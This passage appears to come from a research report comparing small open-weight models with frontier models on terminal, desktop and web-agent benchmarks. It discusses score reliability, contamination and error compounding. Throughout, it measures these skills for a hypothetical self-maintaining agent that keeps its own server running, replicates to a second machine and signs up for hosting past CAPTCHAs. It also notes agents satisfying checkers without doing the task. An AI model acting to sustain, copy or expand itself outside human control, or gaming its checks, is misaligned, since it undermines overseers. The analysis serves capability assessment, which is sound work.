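| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2 | 66.1 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 83.4 | 57.3 |

The two testers' scores in Terminus 2 never differ by more than 3 points, which is roughly the margin of error. Vals AI's 58.4% for the small model comes from the same harness, so it is fairly credible. The testers disagree more in the AI companies' own harnesses, and their scores for GPT-5.5 in Codex are 26 points apart. Vals AI's Codex runs took 3 minutes 22 seconds on average, less than half as long as its Terminus 2 runs with the same model, so a lower reasoning setting may explain the gap. Vals AI's Codex score alone would place GPT-5.5 slightly below a model that runs on a gaming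 graphics card.

Qwen3.8-27B trails Claude Fable 5 by 22 points on this benchmark if 58.4% is right, and by about 7 if Qwen's own score is right. The lag in time barely depends on which score is used. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, nine months before Qwen3.8-27B, and the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists it at 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Google's own harness. The Terminus 2 result is above both scores for Qwen3.8-27B, which puts the lag at nine months or more, longer than the estimate for Qwen3.6-27B on the older version of the benchmark.

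Scoring methods can also mark correct code as wrong. In a test on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, the older coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B scored only 61%, largely because it added explanations after correct code.

Another problem is that anyone can serve an open-weight model, and many people do it badly. Closed models mostly avoid this. Qwen3.8-27B depends on a template that turns the conversation and its tool calls into the text format the model learned in training. In the discussion titles on the model's Hugging Face page, one user reports that this template crashes when a tool call's arguments arrive as a plain string, as they do in OpenAI-style software. Another asks about tool calls failing one time in ten, and a third describes the model intermittently ignoring a language instruction after tool results when Alibaba hosts it through the reseller OpenRouter. These complaints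 are unverified, but if one tool call in ten really failed, a forty-step task would lose about four steps, and a benchmark would count those failures against the model.

Even a careful team can get different scores for the same model from one month to the next. Ivison and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-9B at 41.9% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of tasks, in the first version of their paper and at 49.4% in the revised one. Between versions, they changed the harness, sandbox software and graphics cards, and dropped four of the 100 tasks because the new sandbox couldn't run them reliably. In the first version, they also tried the model in four harnesses, and its score ranged from 36.0% to 44.1%.

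### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. The crudest form is contamination, where the test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Testers usually look for it by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test.

The Tmax experiments show that searching training data for benchmark text can miss most of the effect of training on similar tasks. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 13,600 synthetic terminal tasks. They found no run of 13 tokens in the task descriptions that also appeared in Terminal-Bench 2.0 or Terminal-Bench Lite. The training still raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%. A developer could therefore gain about 9 points this way and truthfully report that the search found no contamination.

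Practice in a terminal evidently taught the trained model something general, so at least part of such a gain is real. In the first version of the paper, the model also improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. But the training distorts the comparison between a model that has had this practice and one that hasn't, because their benchmark scores exaggerate the difference in how well they do unfamiliar work.

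Part of the gain may also come from speed. When zhiyuanhusf trained Qwen3.6-27B further on terminal tasks, the new versions beat the original under default time limits but scored about the same under generous ones. The training may have done more to help the model finish sooner than to help it solve new problems.

### When two scores are comparable

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark. Terminal-Bench's maintainers changed 28 of the 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1 after finding that some failures came from outdated software, mismatched resources or faulty instructions. In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.3% on version 2.0 and 63.4% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 drops the tasks that models were routinely solving, which helps explain the 6% that Artificial Analysis reported for Qwen3.8-27B.

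Scores being compared should also use the same harness, time limits, hardware, reasoning effort and numerical precision, and each should be an average of several runs. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability* recommends scepticism about any difference below 3 points when the settings are undocumented. That threshold looks too low for small models, since changing the limits alone shifted Qwen3.6-27B's score by about 14 points.

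Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids some of this trouble. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than necessary, then chose limits low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. This reduced timeouts and errors, but a model running slowly on a home graphics card could still run out of time.

Time limits don't fully explain one large discrepancy. AI-Radar's *Qwen Models Challenge Giants on Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 24.6% on the public leaderboard in a harness called little-coder, against 51.5% in Qwen's own tests. If default limits lowered this model's score by 14 points, as they did for its dense counterpart, another 13 points remain unexplained. Qwen3.5-9B also scored only 9.2% in little-coder, less than half the 21.0% that Ivison and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. Running the 35B model in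 both harnesses on one machine, with the same limits, would show whether little-coder is responsible.

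## Terminal, system administration and software setup tasks

A model that kept itself running would work mostly at a command line. On a home PC, it depends on a graphics driver, the libraries that let programs use the graphics card, a server program, the weights file and a harness. If an overnight update installed a driver that the server couldn't use, the agent would have to read the error message, find out which versions match, install them, restart the server and check that it answers requests. The agent can do all of this by reading and writing text, which suits a language model better than using settings menus.

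Small setup faults are easy to run into. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* reports malformed tool calls, mismatched parsers, chat-template problems and errors from cloud GPU providers during attempts to get the model working in OpenAI's Codex CLI. A self-maintaining agent would have to fix such problems in its own installation.

A model that maintains the server it runs on would also have to prepare for some failures in advance, because when the server goes down, so does the model. One solution is a supervisor program that restarts the server and undoes the last update if the restart fails. Setting one up is ordinary system administration. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on recordings of real terminal sessions, the system administration category covers configuring, maintaining and repairing services, user accounts, disk partitions,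 kernel settings and the boot process.

### One task from instruction to test

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated Linux system that starts from a saved image), limits on time, memory and processing power, and a set of tests. In an example from Vals AI, the agent has to train fastText, a small text classifier, on Yelp reviews and save the model as /app/model.bin. The model must be under 150 MB and reach at least 62% accuracy on reviews the agent can't see.

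The harness starts the container and sends the model the instruction. In Terminus 2, the harness used for many of the scores below, the model outputs terminal input in JSON, a text format for structured data. If the JSON is missing or invalid, the harness sends a warning and prompts the model again.

A sensible agent would start by looking at a few rows of the data. FastText expects each line of text to carry a label, so the agent may have to write a short conversion script before it can train anything. It would then train a first version and measure the accuracy on reviews it had set aside. If the accuracy is too low, letting fastText use pairs of words usually helps, but at the default settings the program then reserves 2 million slots of 100 numbers each:

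2,000,000 × 100 × 4 bytes = 800 MB

That is more than five times the size limit. The agent has to reduce the number of slots or compress the model, then train and measure again, and each round uses some of its time.

When the agent stops or runs out of time, the tests check the saved model. The model must pass every test to get any credit, so a highly accurate model that exceeds the size limit at 151 MB scores zero.

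As of version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench harness copies the agent's output files into a second container and tests them there, which prevents many ways of cheating. It also shows the agent how much time it has.

### What changed in version 2.1

According to the Terminal-Bench team, nine of the 28 tasks changed in version 2.1 had broken because something outside the container had changed. Eight had limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. One of the tasks with faulty instructions called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, a different database language. Harbor, the platform that distributes the benchmark, counts 26 modified tasks rather than 28 and also lists protections against cheating among the changes.

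Nine of the 89 tasks broke within about six months, even though the team had saved complete images of the containers to keep them from changing. This is limited evidence about maintenance, but a home server that installs updates would presumably break at least as often.

Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran 19 agents on both versions in *Benchmarks as Software*. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. They also found that the same OpenAI model could score up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. They concluded that the harness slowed the model down rather than making it less capable.

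The corrections also helped less in Terminus 2. In 14 before-and-after comparisons published by Snorkel AI, a sponsor of the benchmark, scores rose by an average of 7.1 points in the AI companies' own harnesses and 2.5 points in Terminus 2. Testers often run small models in Terminus 2, so the extra time it takes affects those models too.

### Scores on version 2.1

The Accio Team (2026), in *Occamy-1.0*, compared six 35B-A3B models. The team ran four of them, including its own Occamy-1.0, and took the other two scores from the models' official pages or from Artificial Analysis. The highest frontier scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*:

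| Model | Parameters | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 73.0% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 58.4% | Vals AI |
| Ornith-1.5 | 35B-A3B | 67.8% | Model page or Artificial Analysis, cited by the Accio Team |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 63.4% | Qwen |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32B | 62.6% | K2 Team |
| Nex-N2-mini | 35B-A3B | 60.7% | Model page or Artificial Analysis, cited by the Accio Team |
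| Occamy-1.0 | 35B-A3B | 59.0% | Accio Team |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 30B | 51.7% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B-A3B | 49.5% | Accio Team |
| Agents-A1 | 35B-A3B | 41.6% | Accio Team |
| BigBang-1.0 | 35B-A3B | 33.7% | Accio Team |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 91.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 89.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 88.8% | Accio Team |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 87.6% | Vals AI |

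Qwen3.8-27B trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 33 points by the independent figure and fails nearly five times as many tasks. By Qwen's own figure, it trails by 18 points and fails about three times as many. Muse Glimmer's score warrants some caution because Qwen, a competitor, reported it and doesn't say whether it ran the model itself.

The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 help explain why the two figures for Qwen3.8-27B are so far apart. Qwen lists Opus 4.6 at 78.2%, while Snorkel AI reports 63.8% in Terminus 2. This 14.4-point gap is close to the 14.6-point gap between Qwen's and Vals AI's scores for the small model, which suggests that Qwen's test conditions raised both models' scores by about the same amount. However, Qwen ran Opus at maximum effort, and Snorkel AI may not have. The small model is about 5 points behind Opus 4.6 both in Qwen's results and in those from Vals AI and Snorkel AI, so Qwen's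 comparison looks fair even if its absolute scores are high.

The little-coder harness is the most likely reason that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored only 24.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Accio Team scored 49.5% with the same model on version 2.1, which is close to the 51.5% that Qwen reported on version 2.0.

The six models of the same size score between 33.7% and 67.8%, so training makes a large difference. However, the Accio Team didn't measure the two highest scores, so the true spread may be narrower.

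A good score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 doesn't carry over to harder tasks. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks, with more long-running work and some tasks that involve networks of several containers. GLM-5.2, the 753-billion-parameter open model, scored 82.7% on version 2.1 in the Accio Team's test, close to Claude Fable 5's 83.8% on the official leaderboard. On version 3.0, Fable 5 scored 33.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 5.1%.

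Terminal-Bench 4.0 keeps 66 of those tasks. Only two were removed for being too easy, so Qwen3.8-27B's score of 6% (about four tasks) is mainly due to the harder task set introduced in version 3.0. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 67.2%. Snorkel AI lists 35.8% for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model about twelve times the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

### Administration compared with other work

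How small models do on administration in particular is harder to establish, because most testers publish only an overall score. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) gives a breakdown for Qwen3-32B before and after extra training on synthetic terminal tasks. The trained version is called Nemotron-Terminal. *openJiuwen* (2026) gives one for four combinations of harness and frontier model:

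| Category | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal 32B | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 6.7% | 31.1% | 78–96% |
| Software engineering | 5.0% | 31.7% | 81–91% |
| Debugging | 0.0% | 33.3% | 92–100% |

The small models were tested on version 2.0 and the frontier models on version 2.1, and both small models are well behind the current best of their size, so the table is more useful for comparing categories than for measuring the gap between the two groups. System administration looks about as hard as software engineering for both groups. If the same is true of Qwen3.8-27B, it would complete roughly 58 to 73% of the administration tasks.

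That estimate is rough because the category has only nine tasks. The percentages are consistent with five attempts per task, which would mean training raised Qwen3-32B from 3 successes in 45 attempts to 14. The breakdown doesn't show which tasks the model passed, so readers can't compare its results on, say, configuring a mail server and repairing a broken one.

System administration may depend less on model size than software engineering does. The smallest Nemotron-Terminal model scored 9.2% on software engineering and 22.2% on administration, while the 32B version scored 31.7% and 31.1%. Perhaps administration relies more on knowing standard commands and less on long reasoning. But the two models' administration scores differ by only four attempts, which could easily be chance.

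*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the official difficulty labels for 20 of the tasks: 2 easy, 12 medium and 6 hard. The tasks most like upkeep are all labelled medium, including one on the mailing-list program Mailman, one on building a compiled Python extension and one on a truncated database. The hard tasks include writing a data compressor and fixing the garbage collector of the OCaml programming language, which a self-maintaining agent would rarely if ever need to do. A model's overall score may therefore understate how well it handles routine upkeep.

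These tasks were difficult even for frontier agents fairly recently. In June 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) listed 12 tasks that Warp, a new agent, had solved but Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4, had not, with five attempts each. The tasks included configuring a web server that updates from a Git repository and repairing a machine with a broken network.

### Getting software to run in the first place

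Terminal-Bench containers often come with much of the necessary software. Two benchmarks from 2025, SetupBench and EnvBench, test only the earlier step of getting software to run. In SetupBench, an agent starts on a bare Linux system and has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, and set up databases or background services. A fixed command then checks the result. EnvBench uses existing code repositories and automatically checks for missing imports in Python projects and compilation errors in Java and Kotlin projects.

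Both papers tested models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so their scores are a poor guide to current small models. One error reported in SetupBench still matters because it would be particularly harmful on an unattended machine. Agents sometimes made changes that lasted only for the current terminal session, so the installation worked when the agent tested it but would fail after the next restart.

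In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Qwen describes using agents to turn known bugs and their fixes into training tasks. For each bug, an agent had to build a working container and write a script that distinguished the broken code from the repaired code by running it. Some agents took shortcuts and relied on superficial checks. Qwen filtered out scripts that didn't work and trained a separate model to build environments better.

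An agent that looks after its own server has nobody to screen out its bad checks. If it only confirms that the server process exists, it won't notice when the server has started but can't load the model's weights. Sending the server a short request and reading the reply would catch this fault with almost no extra work.

### A container that resets and a machine that doesn't

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per task, but many faults on a real machine take longer than that to appear. A program that leaks 50 MB of memory an hour leaks 0.4 GB in eight hours, too little to notice on an ordinary PC. After a week it has leaked 8.4 GB, and the machine may start killing other programs to free memory. Log files that slowly fill a disk and security certificates that expire after 90 days cause similar delayed problems.

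Fault-finding tests can also avoid the problem of a machine that changes during the test. In ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, an agent uses saved records to find the cause of a failure in a cluster of servers. The records don't change while the agent works, and it doesn't have to repair anything.

In a benchmark, the model normally runs outside the container, so no command inside the container can stop it. But an agent that maintains the machine it runs on may shut itself down halfway through a repair if it installs the wrong driver or fills the GPU's memory with another program.

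The largest difference is what happens after a failed attempt. A benchmark harness throws the container away and starts the next attempt from a clean copy. On a live machine, the next attempt starts with whatever the last one left behind. Suppose each attempt fixes a fault with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of leaving the machine beyond the agent's ability to repair. If the agent keeps trying, and the probabilities stay the same each time, then:

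chance of eventual repair = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

Suppose an agent can keep retrying a task, where p is its chance of succeeding on each attempt and d is the chance that a failed attempt leaves the system too damaged to try again. If every attempt starts from a clean copy of the system, d is zero and the agent eventually succeeds at any task it has some chance of solving. If p is 60%, it eventually succeeds 94% of the time when d is 10% and 75% of the time when d is 50%.

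Terminal-Bench scores give some idea of p but not of d, because an agent that passes the tests gets full credit even if it has damaged something they don't cover. From version 3.0 onwards, the tests have access only to the files that the harness copies out, so damage elsewhere in the container can't affect the score.

An agent can reduce d by making its own clean copy. Many Linux file systems can save a snapshot of the disk in seconds, and a supervisor program can restore it if the server doesn't come back online after a change. This takes no great skill, but the agent has to do it before every risky step, including those that don't look risky. If the disk itself fails, a snapshot on it doesn't help, and the agent needs a working copy on a second machine. Replication tests measure more directly whether a model can set one up.

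## Using a computer and the web through screenshots

A self-maintaining agent needs some things that are hard to get from a command line. To rent a second machine, it would usually have to open an account on a hosting company's website, fill in a form, pass a test meant to keep out bots, and pay. Once it has the account, it can often do the rest from a terminal.

A vision agent operates a computer from screenshots. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model finds the relevant element on the screen and outputs an action, such as clicking at specific coordinates, typing text or pressing a key. The harness performs the action, waits a few seconds for the screen to update, and takes another screenshot. The model then has to work out from the new screenshot whether the action had the intended effect.

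### Grounding errors and planning errors

Suppose the agent has filled in a form and decides to save it. That decision is planning, and finding the Save button's position on the screen, say 1,210 pixels from the left and 640 from the top, is grounding. If the agent aims 80 pixels too far left and hits Cancel, it has made a grounding error, whereas clicking Save accurately with a required field still empty is a planning error.

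A fault in the harness can look like either. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes a web agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and a code template written for a different model. In its first full run, none of its 1,312 clicks landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. The service running the model was shrinking each screenshot from 1920 × 1080 pixels to about 1440 × 810, and the harness used the model's coordinates without scaling them back up:

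screen position = model's position × 1920 ÷ 1440

The model located its targets accurately, but its coordinates were scaled incorrectly, so a click it placed at (284, 396) should have gone to (379, 528). After the scaling was corrected and some smaller changes were made, the agent solved 20 of 24 practice tasks instead of 8.

Failures on long tasks are hard to diagnose, because one bad click can ruin an otherwise well-planned run. *ComponentBench* (2026) points out that pure grounding tests are too narrow, because they check whether a model can locate an element but leave out the short sequences of actions that many modern controls need, such as opening a calendar, changing the month and picking a day.

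Small models also make a broader kind of grounding error, in which they click accurately on the wrong item. *EgoUseBench* (2026) classifies 604 failed website runs from four models, including Qwen3.5-27B. In ordinary computer use, 90% of the failures came from matching the user's description or picture to the wrong item on the site. When the benchmark made the user's request harder to follow, this remained the most common error for Qwen3.5-27B, while two of the other models more often pursued a target that the user had changed or never made clear.

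### From specialised models to general ones

In July 2025, general-purpose small models could barely operate a desktop. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the officially verified results. Models trained specifically to use graphical interfaces did much better. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4% and OpenCUA-32B scored 34.8%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.6%.

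These specialised models were also cheap to run. *Fara-7B* (2025) reports that Microsoft's 7B web agent completed 38.4% of tasks on WebTailBench, its developers' own benchmark, at about 7 cents per task, compared with 25.7% at $1.52 for OpenAI's computer-use-preview. By April 2026, H Company's specialised Holo3-35B-A3B had reached 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1%.

General vision-language models, which handle both text and images, have since caught up. Qwen reports these scores for its two recent 27B models:

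| Benchmark | Setting | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Linux desktop | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| WebArena-Verified | Hosted copies of websites | 48.8 | 64.8 | – |
| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 70.3 | 81.9 | 62.0 |

The OSWorld score rose 20 points in less than four months. Qwen3.8-27B scores 84.3%, about the same as much larger closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 (83.5%) and Claude Fable 5 (86.0%). These differences are too small to rank the three, because a single run over OSWorld's 361 tasks has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points. On this benchmark alone, small models are nearly level with the frontier.

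Nobody seems to have published an independent run of Qwen3.8-27B on any of the three benchmarks. The official OSWorld list ends a week before the model came out. It gives Qwen3.7-Plus 73.3%, the same score Qwen reports, which is mildly reassuring about Qwen's own figures. Training on similar tasks could still account for part of the jump.

The Qwen team says the downloadable version of Alibaba's largest open model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, accepts only text, so it can't work from screenshots.

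### Independent tests on a wider range of software

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested eight models on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. After each run, a program inspected the application's files and settings, with about seven checks per task. An agent succeeded only if it passed all of them. The times below multiply the average number of steps by the average time per step:

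| Model | OSWorld-Verified, as reported | OpenComputer success | Checks passed | Approximate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 88.4% | 5 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 76.6% | 11 min |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 70.7% | 20 min |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 59.4% | 32 min |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 38.1% | 11 min |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 31.7% | 12 min |
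| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 27.8% | 12 min |

GPT-5.4 leads Qwen3.5-27B by 19 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 36 points on this benchmark. The 8B and 9B models did far worse than Qwen3.5-27B, and GUI-Owl, a specialised model, scored about a ninth of what it did on OSWorld. Qwen3.5-27B usually completed much of each task but often missed at least one requirement.

Some of this may be due to the set-up rather than the models. The closed model Gemini 3 Flash scored only 16.4% when Wei and colleagues had it write actions in a format borrowed from Qwen's models. But that format should have suited the Qwen models, so it doesn't explain their drop.

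Qwen3.8-27B is two releases newer than Qwen3.5-27B, the 27B model in this test. It would score about 48% on OpenComputer if it lost the same proportion of its OSWorld score as Qwen3.5-27B did, and about 77% if it lost only as much as GPT-5.4 did. Its actual OpenComputer score would largely show how far its OSWorld score can be trusted.

The small models' times were measured on two H100s, which are data-centre GPUs. A gaming GPU would probably be slower, which matters because a web page may log the user out after half an hour.

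One outside team also had trouble reproducing the published OSWorld score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In a discussion on Qwen's download page for the model, the team reports a large gap but gives no figure. It allowed only 15 steps per task, which could explain much of the gap. On Yutori's list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 42.9% with 15 steps to 62.9% with 100. The small models of 2025 gained much less from extra steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B went from 24.5% to 27.4%, and OpenCUA-32B from 29.7% to 34.8%.

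### Live websites

Web benchmarks differ in how much of the real web they include. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes the main types. Mind2Web compares an agent's actions with a recording and counts any deviation as a failure, even if the agent's route would have worked. WebArena runs its own websites, so the sites stay the same between tests. WebVoyager sends agents to 15 real sites, where a redesign can make a task impossible.

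Small models have done surprisingly well on some live tests. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, trained a 4B model by letting it practise on real websites. They compared it with earlier agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and on DeepShop, which tests shopping with several requirements at once:

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL-4B | 67.0% | 64.0% |
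| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 58.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, the untrained starting point | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.3% | 11.6% |

The 4B model's lead over GPT-5 is uncertain because Yang and colleagues took the GPT-5, OpenAI, Fara and UI-TARS scores from earlier work, and the websites may have changed since. They also ran their agent through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block bots. Still, the agent scored about twice as high as its untrained starting point in the same study, so practice on live sites helped.

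An older small model compares less favorably with frontier models on WebRetriever, a stricter test that covers 800 live sites. In its hardest track, the agent must find an exact answer by operating the site itself. On the leaderboard that Han reproduces, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 47% of tasks, Kimi K3 on 28% and the older small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on 8%. The leaderboard includes no current small model.

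Scoring also introduces errors. Open-ended web tasks often have no simple test for success, so evaluators use another model to judge the screenshots. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, but passed 7 failures and failed 14 successes. On desktop tasks, Wei and colleagues found that a model judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while their checking program agreed with people on 113. The judge could miss mistakes that look small on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

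### What goes wrong on a page

Many failures on live sites have little to do with the agent's reasoning. Han sorted the results for 100 public WebRetriever tasks by the best outcome across all runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. Han's network couldn't reach the sites for 16 tasks, and 13 reference answers were out of date or used a different definition. Six tasks involved obstacles such as an image CAPTCHA or a page the agent couldn't operate. Only about seven failures came from difficult controls and charts or from wrong decisions.

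Clicks that fail without visible signs are more of a problem for the agent itself. Browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, where the screenshot doesn't capture them, and Han's agent clicked one such menu nine times before giving up. Charts embedded from another site sometimes didn't respond to clicks. If a click just missed a text box, the agent's typing went into another field or nowhere.

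The harness can compare the page before and after each action and send the model a message when nothing has changed. Han added these messages on 10 tasks where the agent was stuck in a loop, and the agent still failed all 10. It acknowledged the messages in its reasoning, then repeated the same action. Training seems to make a difference. Yang and colleagues' small model learned to use such messages, and a version trained without them scored 8 points lower on Online-Mind2Web.

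Agents can fail to close pop-ups that move. In one task from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a promotional window drifts across a travel-booking page. The agent aims correctly at the close button, but the window has moved by the time the click arrives. This is a particular problem for slow models such as Qwen3.5-27B, which took 57 seconds per step in Wei and colleagues' test.

Filling in long forms takes care more than accurate clicking. In an expense-claim task from the same benchmark, an agent read the rules, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but such submissions could still have incorrect fields or lack supporting documents. Agents also missed messages that arrived mid-task and changed the request.

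### What a high OSWorld score means

Most OSWorld tasks are short. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark found that the median task, such as filling the background of an image that is already open, needs about six actions, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. People took a median of about two minutes per task and succeeded on 72% of tasks in the original version. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher, but the people were college students who may not have known the software.

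The review also found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that in another 30% an agent could replace much of the clicking with scripts, so a high score may partly reflect coding ability. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. XLANG Lab has kept correcting the benchmark since its major revision in July 2025, which makes scores from different dates harder to compare.

An agent can satisfy the checker without doing what the user wanted, because OSWorld mostly examines the final state of the machine. One task asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet whose cells are too big. The checker only tests whether the zoom level has gone down, so an unreadable 10% would pass. About 8% of tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had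 cheated by downloading the published answers. Loopholes like these probably explain only a small part of an 84% score.

Task length matters more. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, often across several applications. Several models have scores on both versions:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, fully completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
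| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores lowest of the five on the short tasks, but it gets nearly twice as much partial credit on the long ones as the three models just above it. XLANG Lab ran Qwen3.7-Plus with reasoning off, which probably lowered its score, but ran the other two with reasoning on. A model can evidently match a frontier model on OSWorld-Verified and still be far behind it on longer tasks.

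Qwen3.8-27B has no published score on OSWorld 2.0. The nearest comparison is an internal 31B model that scored 66.9% on OSWorld-Verified and 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0, as described in *StateAct* (2026). For frontier models, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The 31B model improved to 43.2% on OSWorld 2.0 with the harness from *StateAct*, in which the agent mostly avoids the screen. Instead, it finds where a program stores its data and edits that data with code. With Claude Opus 4.8 in the same harness, the main agent used the graphical interface in only 1.1% of its steps. A self-maintaining agent could work this way with the software on its own machine, but a hosting company keeps customer accounts on its own servers, so the agent would still have to get through the sign-up page.

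## How small errors add up over a long task

Qwen3.7-Plus completes 73% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified and 3% of the long ones in OSWorld 2.0. Some of that drop occurs because a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Calculating how mistakes add up gives a rough idea of how reliable each step must be before an agent can work alone for weeks. Comparing that calculation with real results also helps show whether small models fail because mistakes accumulate or because they can't do some of the steps.

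### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent:

chance of success = p^n

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes it 90% of the time. The difference of less than one percentage point per step would barely show up on a test of short questions, but it becomes a difference of more than 50 points on the long task.

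The formula also gives the length at which success falls to one half:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate hardly changes a model's score on a short test but doubles the length of task it can finish.

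Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions. They sometimes correct their mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely.

### Ord's half-life

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, with human working time in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by the time a person would need, then:

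chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% time horizon, as in METR's curve. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

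If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32), and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons of about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so real agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

Frontier models also succeed on long tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. OSWorld allows a crude test, because the median long task, from OSWorld 2.0, takes people about 48 times as long as the median short one. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds on 83.5% of the short tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would succeed on 0.835^48, or about 0.02%, of the long ones, but it completes 20.6% of them.

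In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which an agent's failure rate (its hazard rate) falls as the task goes on. The new curve has one more parameter:

chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

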